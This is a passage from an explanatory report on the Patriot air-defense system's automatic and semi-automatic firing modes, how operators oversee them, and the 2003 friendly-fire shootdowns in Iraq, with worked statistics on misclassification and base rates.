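The computer queues threats roughly by the importance of what they threaten and re-sorts the queue every second. The operator's screen shows the new order only when the operator asks for it, but a blinking track number warns when the displayed order is out of date. In a busy fight, the operator may therefore be supervising from an old version of the queue.

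### Two ways to launch

The two engagement modes hardly differ up to this point. In semi-automatic mode, the screen counts down to the moment when a shot has a good chance of success, and the assistant presses a button to engage. If the order comes from battalion, an alert appears in the battery's truck, and the assistant there still has to press the button, so a second person must act before the battery fires.

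In automatic mode, the computer works down the queue and fires when the countdown ends. The crew can set an "operator override time" of up to 30 seconds, which is the minimum time a target must stay on the queue before the computer engages it. If the crew sets it to zero, the system reserves no time for anyone to object. A dash on the screen shows when only this review time is delaying the launch.

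The computer marks a track with an "M" when it predicts that the target will pass behind high ground before the interceptor arrives. The manual advises operators to use their judgment and wait for a better shot, but in automatic mode the computer does not wait for one.

In both automatic and semi-automatic mode, the radar sends one more IFF challenge just before launch. An encrypted reply cancels the engagement. An ordinary unencrypted reply, such as an airliner's transponder sends, puts it on hold. This final challenge cannot protect a jet whose transponder has failed, because the jet sends no reply.

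### A mode borrowed from nuclear defense

Hawley worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. He found its automatic mode so unlike the rest of the system that he asked an engineer at one of the main contractors where the logic came from. The engineer said the company had adapted it from Safeguard, which the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s as its first operational system for shooting down ballistic missiles.

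Safeguard was designed to intercept the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. No airliners or returning fighters fly there, and mistakenly holding fire could mean losing a city or a missile field, so it made sense to let the computer run the battle once a person had authorized it to start. The same approach could be unsafe for Patriot, which works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft, enemy aircraft and missiles share the sky and a radar has many more chances to misclassify a track.

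The evidence for this inheritance is one engineer's remark, which Hawley reported decades later. But the engineer was in a position to know, and the argument about the two environments would hold even if the code had come from elsewhere.

Hawley's team concluded that the automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft because its logic was "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous cases. Hawley recalls that when Patriot entered service, the official guidance to crews was not to use the mode. Designers had kept it because it was available and might be useful in a Cold War emergency.

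The 1987 manual does not fit this account well. It calls automatic the "preferred engagement mode" because of the expected intensity of future wars. This preference must have applied to aircraft, since CSIS, a Washington research institute, dates the deployment of Patriot's first upgrade against ballistic missiles to July 1988. The guidance may have changed between 1984 and 1987. Hawley mentions a school of thought in the Army that favored automatic operation, and the manual left the choice of mode to each unit's standing procedures. The manual is better evidence of the Army's official preference in 1987 than a recollection from 2017, but it does not show how often crews switched the mode on.

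### The Scuds of 1991

The automatic mode was first used in combat against ballistic missiles. The 1988 upgrade, PAC-1, changed the software so that Patriot could engage short-range ballistic missiles. A second upgrade, PAC-2, also changed the interceptor's fuze, warhead and guidance. Units received the new interceptor during the build-up to the 1991 Gulf War and during the war itself. It could still engage aircraft, and the software set its fuze to suit the type of target.

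According to Hawley, crews switched Patriot to automatic mode to keep up with Iraq's Scud attacks. The number of Scuds that Patriot stopped is still disputed. Hawley declines to judge, while Bertuccelli quotes the physicist Theodore Postol, a prominent critic of the system, as putting the interception rate at "possibly even 0%". The Army, however, believed that automatic mode had proved effective, and this belief influenced its later decisions.

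Hawley also heard reports of near misses in which the automatic mode had misclassified friendly aircraft, though no such mistake brought down an aircraft in that war. The reports were anecdotal and cannot be used to estimate an error rate. But they suggest that the danger Hawley's team had described in using the mode against aircraft remained when crews turned it on for Scud missiles, because friendly jets were still in front of the radar.

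After 1991, the Army used Patriot mainly against ballistic missiles. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reviews how well the Army had fitted the system to its operators. Hawley writes that control shifted "by degrees" from manual operation to supervision as engineers added automation, without any single decision to hand firing over to the computer.

### A veto, but little steering

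Hawley's main complaint about the automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He finds that operators have few opportunities to influence how the computer conducts an engagement once it is under way.

The Army's manuals seem to contradict him. *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, a 1997 field manual, says the operator can override any automatic engagement decision. The 1987 manual describes several ways to do this. The operator can relabel a track, put a hold on it, or change the weapons control status of the area around it. The operator can also drop the track, though the radar will probably find it again. As a last resort, the operator can switch off the radar, which stops all engagements but also blinds the battery and destroys any interceptors already in flight.

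Nearly all of these controls let the operator stop the computer from firing. To use them, the operator must notice a particular track, doubt it and act before the countdown ends. The other controls, such as the review time and the hold zones, depend on what the crew foresaw. The 1987 manual describes no intermediate mode in which the computer would fire at well-established threats but leave doubtful ones to the operator. An Aegis captain, by contrast, has four settings and can apply them to different kinds of target.

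Patriot later gained something similar. Hawley writes that in 2003 some batteries were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", which implies that a crew could set automatic fire for ballistic missiles separately from aircraft. This separation works only if the system classifies targets correctly, because a jet misclassified as a ballistic missile falls under the automatic setting.

So the complaint is fair, if a little overstated. Patriot's operators have a real veto, but they have to find the mistake themselves.

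### Launcher status as a second switch

Each Patriot launcher has a key that transfers control from its crew to the control truck. After turning it, the crew has one minute to get at least 90 m away. Operators in the truck can then keep the launchers on standby or set them to ready. While every launcher is on standby, the computer can track targets and build its queue, but the battery cannot fire.

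| Engagement mode | All launchers on standby | At least one launcher ready |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | No launch | No launch until an operator engages a track |
| Automatic | No launch; eligible tracks wait | Launch at an eligible track unless an operator stops it |

Keeping launchers on standby in automatic mode gives commanders another chance to check a track before anything fires, much as the Aegis officer's key does. But the order that ends the standby, "bring your launchers to ready", amounts to an order to fire if there is already an eligible track. In semi-automatic mode, the same order is only a precaution, and the crew can go on checking the track. This difference creates a risk of mode error, and Hawley describes how such an order led to the loss of the U.S. Navy F/A-18 in 2003.

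The person who gives the order may also be in a different truck from the mode switch. A battalion director can tell several batteries to make ready, but how each battery responds depends on the mode someone else has set.

The built-in review time may not delay firing once a launcher is ready. Suppose a crew has set it to 10 seconds (an invented figure), and a track has been in the queue for 25 seconds while the launchers were on standby. By the logic of the 1987 manual, the review time has already passed, and the computer could fire as soon as a launcher is ready.

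### Who authorizes fire elsewhere

Patriot's two modes have different ancestors. The system's immediate predecessor was Hawk, an Army anti-aircraft missile system. Hawley, who served as an air defense officer in the early 1970s, places Hawk and semi-automatic Patriot on the same line of development. Patriot's computer gives its operators somewhat more help, but a person decides on each engagement in both Hawk and semi-automatic Patriot. Hawk's crews had to do more of the work, which left them less able to cope with a large raid but kept them familiar with the tracks they were shooting at.

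In Safeguard, the human decision came much earlier, at the start of the battle. This is similar to an Aegis officer leaving the key at green during a mass attack.

THAAD (Terminal High Altitude Area Defense), a newer American system, defends against longer-range ballistic missiles than Patriot does. It intercepts them far above where aircraft fly, so misidentifying a target is much less likely to kill a pilot. In this respect it is closer to Safeguard than to Patriot.

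A THAAD battery can work under centralized, decentralized or autonomous control, depending on who holds engagement authority. Under centralized control, a higher headquarters must approve the shot. Under decentralized control, the battery may fire within its standing orders while the headquarters watches and can intervene. Under autonomous control, the battery has lost contact with its headquarters and its own crew must decide. The term does not mean that the computer fires by itself. Patriot units use the same vocabulary, so a Patriot battery can be "autonomous" and semi-automatic at once, with a soldier authorizing every launch.

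The table compares the settings for which public sources describe the person's part in firing.

| System | Setting | What the person does | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | Operator control, with some computer support | Decides on each engagement | Hawley |
| Patriot | Semi-automatic | Presses a button to engage each target | U.S. Army |
| Patriot | Automatic, launchers on standby | Brings launchers to ready, which releases any eligible track | Hawley |
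| Patriot | Automatic, launchers ready | Monitors, and can override an engagement | *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* |
| Safeguard | Near-autonomous | Gives permission for the battle to begin | Hawley |

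## What happened in the Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003?

Patriot batteries were involved in three friendly-fire incidents during the first two weeks of the invasion of Iraq. A battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado, an American F-16 fired at a battery's radar, and a battery in Iraq shot down a U.S. Navy F/A-18. Britain published a detailed summary of its inquiry into the Tornado shootdown. U.S. Central Command, the American headquarters that ran the war, released much less, so accounts of the other two incidents depend heavily on journalists and people who worked with the Army.

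### The Tornado

Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) puts its loss at 2:48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It was still 22 March in Universal Time, which is why both dates appear in print. The pilot had just begun to descend when a Patriot missile hit the aircraft at 17,938 feet (about 5,500 m). Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams died instantly.

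The battery's crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their display showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. An IFF challenge brought no reply, the track met all the criteria, and the crew launched in self-defense, as their rules of engagement allowed. The RAF Board of Inquiry found that they had about one minute to decide.

According to an article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, the battery fired a single missile, and three minutes passed between the classification and the aircraft's destruction. The three minutes may include the repeated IFF challenge and the missile's flight. But they are hard to reconcile with the Board's finding that the track first met the missile criteria as the Tornado began its descent, because the missile struck when the pilot had only just started descending. The Board's figure of one minute is safer for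 the decision itself.

The crew had little to check the symbol against. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no data link to battalion headquarters and could reach it only by radio through a neighboring battery. The Board thought a fuller picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognize a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. According to The Cove, the other Tornado's IFF was working. On a shared display, the crew might have noticed a track with no IFF response flying home alongside one identified as friendly.

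The crew probably could not have got an answer from battalion by radio before they had to decide, because messages through the other battery took too long. McCarthy (2013) reaches this conclusion in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention*, an MIT thesis that reanalyzes the accident.

The lack of a data link may also explain why the battery could use only one of the coalition's two IFF codes. Coalition aircraft used encrypted Mode 4 and unencrypted Mode 1. The battery's Mode 4 equipment was working, but nobody had loaded the Mode 1 codes. McCarthy explains that the battalion normally sends such data over the link. Without it, the crew would have had to get the codes some other way and type them in.

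The Board counted the missing codes among the contributory factors. With those codes, a Mode 1 reply could have saved the aircraft if only Mode 4 had failed. But the Board thought the IFF's power supply had most likely failed, and a transponder without power may not have answered in either mode.

Nobody knew about the fault. Ground crew had tested Mode 4 before the engines started but did not test the other modes. A British Rapier missile unit that regularly challenged departing aircraft logged no problem with ZG710, but McCarthy points out that the unit may have failed to challenge the aircraft or to notice that it did not reply. The Board found no firm evidence that ZG710 answered any challenge during the mission.

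The navigator checked the IFF switches at the proper times, and the Board ruled out that he had turned the system off, deliberately or by accident. Some power failures produced no warning in the cockpit. These findings contradict a story that circulated among the Patriot units. In the investigation *Blue On Blue*, Riggs (2004), a Texas television reporter who had traveled with a Patriot battalion, says that the first news to reach one battery blamed the dead airmen. Published news reports also claimed that the airmen had failed to switch on their IFF.

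ZG710 was on the correct route, flying at the published speeds and heights for a return to Ali Al Salem. According to the Board, the route might have been different if its planners had considered the positions of the Patriot batteries and the areas their missiles covered. There was a separate procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but the crew thought theirs was working and had no reason to use it. The Board also found the instructions on flying without IFF misleading.

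Separate headquarters were responsible for the airspace and the Patriot batteries. An American-led air operations center in Saudi Arabia coordinated the airspace and had tactical control of air defense, while the land commander in Kuwait had operational command of the Army's Patriots. Each headquarters had liaison staff, but McCarthy concludes that they did not coordinate air and ground activity properly.

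The other contributory factors concerned Patriot and the way the Army used it. The system's criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were very broad, the rules of engagement did not stop a crew from firing in self-defense at a misclassified friendly aircraft, and crews had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The Board believed that the computer would probably have reclassified the track if the crew had waited, because the Tornado's flight path was changing. The aircraft resembled a missile for only part of its descent, but the crew had to decide during that part.

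Accounts differ on the weapons control status. The Cove says the battery was at weapons tight, while Riggs reports that the battalion he accompanied was at weapons free. Both statuses permit firing at a track labeled hostile, so the difference hardly affects the explanation.

Central Command's own inquiry gave a narrower explanation, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules and had not been negligent, and nobody faced discipline. The Board agreed that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented the shot, but its longer list explains more, because a silent transponder alone does not make an aircraft look like a missile.

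### Which mode was the Tornado's battery in?

StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2004) states that the Patriots involved in the shootdowns were set to fire automatically, but it cites no source and treats the two losses together. The word "autonomous" has probably added to the confusion. The Ministry of Defence uses the term, much as THAAD crews do, for a battery operating without its normal link to headquarters. Flight International (2004) changed this to "autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic fire. The magazine also described the operators as newly trained, whereas the Board called them fully trained.

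The stronger evidence points to semi-automatic mode. The Board says the crew launched the missile, had a minute to decide whether to engage, and would probably have saved the aircraft by delaying. In automatic mode, the system would have launched unless the crew stopped it, so doing nothing would not have delayed the launch. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* describes soldiers firing on the computer's recommendation, and The Cove calls the tactical control officer the engagement authority. Both accounts may depend on the official inquiries, so they add little independent support.

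Hawley writes that after the Tornado's loss, commanders ordered batteries to put their launchers on standby so that the system could "remain" in automatic mode, which implies that at least some batteries were already using that mode. But a battery in tactical ballistic missile automatic mode would presumably still wait for an operator before firing at an anti-radiation missile.

That would make Hawley's account consistent with the Board's, though no public source confirms that the crew in Kuwait had set their battery this way. A person very probably authorized the shot that killed Main and Williams, relying on a label the computer had assigned.

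### The F-16

The next incident came on 24 March, about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. According to Central Command's first statement, which appears in Fox News' *F-16 Fires on Patriot Missile Battery*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired an AGM-88 anti-radiation missile at the radar. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. The day before, another Patriot crew had fired at what it mistook for an anti-radiation missile.

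Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, suggested in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a ‘Friendly Fire’ Failing* that the pilot probably knew a ground-based missile radar was tracking him, but perhaps not whose it was. Coyle thought the pilot had done the right thing. The Air Force maintained that the pilot had not recognized the radar as a Patriot.

Other pilots were less apologetic. One F-16 pilot said the damaged radar was one fewer that could target them. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* quotes the historian Benjamin Lambeth, who found that many allied pilots feared Patriot more than any Iraqi anti-aircraft missile. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, some pilots released chaff, maneuvered hard and called surveillance aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

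The Los Angeles Times reports that the battery locked on in preparation for firing, which is a stronger claim than Central Command made. A lock shows that a radar is tracking an aircraft, but not that a person or computer has decided to fire on it. None of these accounts reports a Patriot launch.

Much less is known about the battery that the F-16 attacked than about the one in Kuwait. No detailed account has become public of what its display showed, how much time the crew had or how they reasoned. StrategyPage's *Air Defense* (2003) claims that the crew had taken cover from Iraqi mortar fire and left the radar and launcher on automatic. If so, nobody was watching the display, and being under cover may have helped the crew escape injury. Dawn's *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), an AFP report, also cites an unnamed defense official who said the crew was unhurt because the radar stood some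 distance from the rest of the battery.

Both explanations could be true, but StrategyPage is the only source for the claim about the mode. An unattended battery in automatic mode could have fired at the F-16, so if StrategyPage is right, either the launchers were not ready or the computer had not marked the F-16 as a target.

The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* says that Central Command completed an inquiry into this incident, but gives none of the findings.

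### The F/A-18

The standby order was in force when a Patriot missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a Navy pilot flying from the carrier *Kitty Hawk*. Hawley thinks the order was meant to give commanders a "second look" at each track.

UPI (2003) reported that White, in his last e-mail home, listed avoiding Patriots among his top concerns. Most accounts date his death to 2 April, but a user-added entry in the Aviation Safety Network's *Accident McDonnell Douglas F/A-18C Hornet 164974, Thursday 3 April 2003* puts it at 00:45 local time on 3 April, which was still 2 April in Universal Time.

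The soldiers on the ground also had reason to be nervous. Riggs had been with their battalion in Kuwait before the invasion and had seen false missile tracks appear repeatedly on its displays. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, threw open the door of the operations center and shouted at the soldiers not to shoot. They told Riggs that they had nearly fired at a Navy F-18. A battery in Jordan had also seen false tracks, but according to an internal Army report, nobody told the Patriot units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

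The battalion had also heard intelligence briefings predicting heavy missile attacks, with chemical warheads, around the Karbala Gap, a narrow stretch of the route to Baghdad. White was flying over that area. So the crews expected both false alarms and real missiles, and they could not safely dismiss a track just because it might be false.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's findings on how the Patriot crews mistook White's F/A-18 for a missile. White and a second F/A-18 were near Karbala, heading back to their ship. One Patriot battery took White's jet for an Iraqi missile and notified the battalion's information and coordination central, which designated the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later, a second battery nearer the front detected the jet, also took it for a missile, and judged that it was heading for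 the battery and the unit the battery was defending.

Each report made the others seem more reliable. Central Command found that the operators grew "increasingly confident" that they were all seeing the same hostile missile. Three reports are strong evidence only if their errors are independent. The batteries used the same kind of radar and software and were looking at the same part of the sky, so one cause could have misled them all.

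Riggs had left the second battery, Echo Battery, before the shootdown, and his account of it comes from unnamed sources. They told him that Echo's display showed a ballistic missile symbol that looked more credible than any false track the crew had seen. The system gave a launch point in Iraq and an impact point on Echo's own position, and indicated that several batteries were tracking the missile. Friendly aircraft were clearly visible elsewhere on the display.

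Nobody has published how long the crews had. Riggs writes only of seconds remaining before the predicted impact when the battalion gave its order.

### "Bring your launchers to ready"

The tactical director in the battalion's truck told the battery to bring its launchers to ready. In Hawley's account, the director meant only to prepare for a possible shot. But the battery was in tactical ballistic missile automatic mode and already had an eligible track, so when the standby ended, the computer immediately engaged the track with the first available launcher.

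The director made a mode error. Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot it under pressure.

The battery's crew might have caught the mistake by calling up extra data on the track, including whether it was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft. Riggs's sources say the interceptors launched before anyone could check. The display then showed that the target had been destroyed, and the crews celebrated.

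Central Command's version differs in that, according to the Post, the command center ordered the launch of two missiles. If that is literally what happened, the automatic mode matters much less, because somebody had decided to fire.

| Question | Central Command, in The Washington Post | Riggs's sources | Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the battalion order? | The launch of two missiles | Echo's launchers brought up to operate | Launchers to ready |
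| What happened next? | Patriot missiles hit the jet | An automated sequence launched two missiles | The first available launcher fired automatically |
| What was the "missile" on the display? | White's jet | White's jet | A false track caused by radar interference |

Hawley and Riggs give more convincing accounts of the order than the Post does. Hawley later took part in the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of these incidents and spoke to the officer who led the Army's inquiry. Riggs published ten months before Central Command released its summary, so his sources were not just repeating it. The Post was condensing a summary and could easily have changed an order that led directly to a launch into an order to launch.

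According to Hawley, an Army board later recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director because he had not terminated the engagement after the missiles launched. This also suggests that he did not deliberately order the launch. If he had, one would expect the board to criticize that decision first. Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and thought the board was judging with hindsight.

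Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. This does not contradict Hawley, because a commander's final decision can differ from a board's recommendation. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reported that Central Command had also found that soldiers violated standard launch procedures. Central Command's summary did not say which ones, so the violation may or may not have involved the order to ready.

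### Did the battery track the jet or a ghost?

According to Central Command, the operators mistook White's jet for a missile. Hawley says that interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile track, which matched neither a real missile nor the jet. Echo's interceptor was a PAC-3, which turns on its own seeker as it nears the expected target and destroys the target by hitting it directly. In Hawley's account, the seeker found no missile where the track had been, but it did find White's F/A-18.

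Postol, in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*, suggests how such a track could arise. A radar measures distance by timing an echo. If a pulse from a second Patriot radar bounces off an aircraft and reaches the first radar slightly after the first radar's own echo, the first radar may register the late pulse as an echo from something farther away. Radio waves travel at about 300,000 km/s, so a delay of 0.1 milliseconds adds 30 km to the measured path. The radar halves this to account for the trip out and back, so the false target appears 15 km beyond the aircraft.

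The ghost also appears higher than the aircraft, because the radar is pointing upwards. In a hypothetical case, a jet is 20 km from the radar at a height of 9 km, and its ghost appears 35 km away along the same line, at a height of nearly 16 km. That is higher than airliners fly, but a descending ballistic missile could pass through that height. Postol calculates that for some aircraft heights and distances between radars, the ghost's height, speed and rate of descent closely match those of a short-range missile.

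He called this an informed guess, and it rests partly on his estimates of where the batteries stood. It fits Hawley's remark about interference. It would also explain how the official and unofficial accounts could each be partly right, since the track would have come from White's jet without showing where the jet was. The jet would have been roughly in the direction of the ghost, but that alone does not show that an interceptor heading for a predicted meeting point would have passed near the jet.

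Some of Riggs's evidence supports Central Command's account. His sources describe two tracks on the battalion's display, one labeled a ballistic missile and the other unknown. There were two jets, so if the unknown track was White's wingman, the missile track was probably White's own jet rather than a ghost track.

After White's jet fell, another battery, Alpha, about 100 miles to the south, saw his wingman's jet change on its display from an unknown track to a ballistic missile. Alpha's officers had orders to launch but waited to examine the flight data, and the wingman's jet survived. Because the order did not itself trigger a launch, Alpha was presumably in semi-automatic mode or still had its launchers on standby. The next day, Echo's display showed 15 ballistic missiles at once, which Riggs's sources believed were friendly aircraft. Echo had lost contact with its battalion and was authorized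 to shoot, but its officers held fire.

But counting two tracks does not rule out a ghost. The display also showed other friendly aircraft, and White's jet may have been among them while a false track appeared nearby. A ghost can also get mixed up with a real aircraft's track and change the aircraft's label. The public evidence slightly favours a misclassified jet, since Central Command had investigated the case and the wingman's track seems to have changed in the same way, but Hawley knows the system well enough that his version remains credible.

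If Echo was tracking the jet itself, the crew might have caught the error by checking its speed. But if it was tracking a ghost, the screen could have shown a missile's speed, and checking it would have made a careful operator more confident in the shot. Recorded radar data might have shown which version was right, but according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

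## Why did the coded criteria match friendly aircraft?

Whichever account of the F/A-18 is right, Patriot's computers twice mislabeled something as a missile. The stored criteria behind those labels work as a classifier, a procedure that sorts objects by testing a few measurable features. A missile classifier can match something harmless (a false alarm) or fail to match a real missile (a miss), and changes that reduce one kind of error usually increase the other.

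The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the U.S. Secretary of Defense, reported that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in the Iraq war. Its batteries were there to stop tactical ballistic missiles, and they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles. A battery therefore had little reason to shoot at a friendly jet unless the computer labeled it as a missile.

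### Limits wide enough for every missile

According to the Ministry of Defence, Patriot recognizes hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including the lack of an IFF reply. The criteria for anti-radiation missiles were "very broad" because they covered the many types available worldwide. The RAF Board of Inquiry thought they should have been "much tauter" and should have reflected the known threat from Iraq.

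The real limits are secret, but an invented example shows how criteria that cover several missiles can also cover an aircraft.

| Invented figures | Speed | Angle of descent |
|---|---|---|
| Slow missile | 200–300 m/s | 2–8° |
| Fast missile | 700–1,000 m/s | 20–60° |
| Criteria covering both | 200–1,000 m/s | 2–60° |
| Returning jet | 240 m/s | 10° |

The jet is descending too steeply to match the slow missile and flying far too slowly to match the fast one, but it still meets the combined criteria because they accept any speed in the range with any angle in the range. If the enemy had only the fast missile, a minimum speed of 700 m/s would exclude the jet without excluding any enemy missiles. Nobody has published whether Patriot's programmers combined their limits in this way.

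A course straight towards the radar is weaker evidence of an attack than it seems. Batteries often stand near the airfields and troops they protect, and friendly aircraft, like the Tornado, fly home to the same places.

Broad limits explain the Tornado's loss better than the F/A-18's. Ignoring air resistance, a ballistic missile fired for maximum range lands at a speed equal to the square root of the product of its range and gravitational acceleration. For a hypothetical missile with a range of 150 km, that is √(150,000 × 9.8), or about 1,200 m/s, roughly five times the speed of a jet flying at 250 m/s. Air resistance would slow the missile, but probably not to a jet's speed.

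The Washington Post noted that Central Command's summary did not explain how anyone confused a plane's radar profile with that of a faster missile. CNA, a research organization that works for the U.S. Navy, attributes the first mistake to the system, which misclassified the jet as a ballistic missile that would land inside the area it was defending (CNA 2018). This somewhat supports the view that Patriot was tracking the jet itself, but it does not explain the difference in speed. Bad radar data would explain that difference more easily than a loose speed limit.

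### Silence as evidence

A Mode 4 reply would have stopped the computer from classifying ZG710 as a missile, even if the aircraft matched the other criteria. Its transponder was not working, so it could not send one.

How strongly a missing reply suggests a missile depends on how often friendly aircraft fail to reply. Missiles never reply, so if 1 percent of friendly aircraft fail to, a missing reply is 100 times as common among missiles as among friendly aircraft. If 20 percent fail to, it is only five times as common. These rates are invented, but the Defense Science Board found that Mode 4 had "performed very poorly" in the war, as it had in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that a lasting fix for this known problem had never won enough support.

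Silence was even weaker evidence in Iraq than in the earlier example of 980 friendly and 20 hostile aircraft. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft), and Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. If 5 percent of the sorties had flown without a working transponder, there would have been 2,050 silent friendly flights. Only about 0.4 percent of silent tracks would then have been missiles, so Patriot had to rely almost entirely on flight profile to tell missiles from friendly aircraft.

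Challenging an aircraft again may not help much either. If a transponder misses 5 percent of challenges at random, it will miss two in a row only 0.25 percent of the time. But if 5 percent of aircraft have no power to the transponder, those aircraft won't reply however many times a battery challenges them. The Board considered lack of power the most likely explanation for ZG710's failure to reply.

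### Routes and reports that never reached the track

A person who knew the published return procedure might have recognized the Tornado ZG710, which was following it. Patriot's software could also use such information, since the 1987 version gave aircraft points for keeping to a safe corridor. But those points helped to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, so they would have been little use to one that the computer had already classified as a missile. This is an inference from the 1987 design and from the fact that ZG710 matched the missile criteria despite following the procedure. The Board did not say whether those criteria took account of return routes.

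The F/A-18 had no return-to-base corridor to follow because planners had decided not to set any up. CNA lists that decision among the missed opportunities to prevent the shootdown. It also lists the failure to use information from an American E-3 radar aircraft, which had tracked both Navy jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot had tracked the jets too, but classified them as unknown. Nobody associated its tracks with the E-3's, so the criteria could not use the E-3's friendly identification.

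The Defense Science Board considered this a weakness of American air defense as a whole. It found that the communication links, the means of matching tracks from different sensors and the overall design for sharing information were inadequate.

Context can matter even when the classification is right. In the last week of December 1990, before the Gulf War began, U.S. Space Command issued five false alarms. According to the Department of Defense's *False Alarms and False Targets*, three of them were caused by real ballistic missiles that Iraq had launched as tests, not attacks.

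### A self-defense rule that relied on the label

The RAF Board found that the self-defense rules for anti-radiation missiles were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft, while Central Command found that the crew had obeyed those rules. Both findings can be true, because the rules permitted self-defense against a missile but included no independent check on the computer's label, which was the main evidence that the aircraft was a missile.

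A second check could have made the rule safer, but only if it used different evidence. Suppose the criteria match one friendly flight in 20,500 and the crew must also get confirmation from another sensor. If that sensor wrongly confirms one in ten of the false matches, the two checks together wrongly match only one friendly flight in 205,000. A second check that uses the same radar track may repeat the mistake and leave the error rate almost unchanged. Even a good check has a drawback, because if the other sensor failed to confirm one real missile in ten, the crew would hold fire while that missile flew towards their radar.

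### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board judged Patriot's missile defense in Iraq a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, with eight successes and one probable success. They also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing aircrew in both. These two errors made up 18 percent of Patriot's 11 engagements in these figures, although the error rate looks very low when measured against 41,000 sorties.

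Both numbers describe the same performance. They differ because friendly aircraft were so much more common than missiles. The share of engagements that are mistaken is:

(F × e) ÷ (F × e + M × d)

Here F is the number of friendly sorties, e is the chance that any one sortie ends in a mistaken engagement, M is the number of missiles and d is the chance that a battery engages any one missile. In the table, e and d stay the same and only F and M change.

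| | Iraq, 2003 | Invented mass attack |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly sorties | 41,000 | 410 |
| Enemy missiles | 9 | 90 |
| Chance of a mistaken engagement per sortie | 1 in 20,500 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Missiles engaged | 9 | 90 |
| Friendly aircraft engaged, on average | 2 | 0.02 |
| Share of engagements that are mistaken | 18% | 0.02% |

In the mass attack, about one engagement in 4,500 would be a mistake, so a commander could reasonably let the system fire at almost anything it labeled a missile. That label was much less trustworthy in 2003, although the criteria were no worse at sorting any particular track. The Defense Science Board made the same point without the calculation. It described largely automatic operation and trust in the software as designed for heavy missile attacks and poorly suited to a war with some 4,000 friendly sorties for every enemy missile.

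The 18 percent figure also combines engagements of supposed ballistic missiles and supposed anti-radiation missiles, which had different results. Ten engagements were against supposed ballistic missiles, and one of those was a mistake. The Defense Science Board's summary mentions no engagement of a real anti-radiation missile, so the Tornado was the only track in its figures that Patriot engaged as one. Hawley describes all 11 as ballistic missile engagements, which is not quite right and obscures the difference. One case cannot establish an error rate, but it fits the RAF Board's complaint about the anti-radiation missile criteria.

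### How far the figures can be trusted

The figure of one error per 20,500 sorties is rough. Many sorties never came within range of a Patriot radar. If only a tenth of all sorties did, the rate would be one in 2,050. But an aircraft could also pass several batteries, and each could observe it many times. About 60 batteries were deployed, and the Defense Science Board put the possible observations of friendly aircraft in the millions, so even a very small chance of error on each one could lead to a shootdown.

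The 18 percent does not depend on how many aircraft flew, but it is based on only two mistakes in 11 engagements. A standard 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 52 percent. If the F/A-18 engagement began with a false track, as Hawley believes, only one friendly aircraft met the criteria because of how it flew, though there would still have been two mistaken engagements.

There may also have been a third mistaken engagement. *"Hundreds" of Patriot False Alarms* (2004) quotes a battle log from about 12 hours before the Tornado's loss, in which a battery "auto engaged a spurious track" and fired before the crew could override it. If the log is accurate, at least three of 12 engagements were mistakes. *Patriot = H.A.L.?* (2004) also gives three out of 12, but that figure is for attacks on friendly targets, which would not include a spurious track. It may include the F-16 incident,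 though no public account of that incident reports a Patriot launch. The matching totals therefore don't confirm each other.

These figures exclude false matches that did not lead to a shot. According to Riggs, other crews saw friendly aircraft labeled as ballistic missiles and held their fire. The criteria must therefore have matched friendly aircraft more often than the shootdowns alone indicate. The actual rate is not public.

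### Narrow or broad?

Tighter criteria would have reduced false alarms, but they might also have let missiles through. As an invented example, suppose friendly aircraft make 20,000 approaches towards Patriot radars during a war. Broad criteria match five of those approaches and catch 98 percent of anti-radiation missiles, while narrow criteria match only one approach but catch 70 percent of the missiles.

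| Missiles the enemy fires | Broad: friends matched | Broad: missiles missed | Narrow: friends matched | Narrow: missiles missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 30 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

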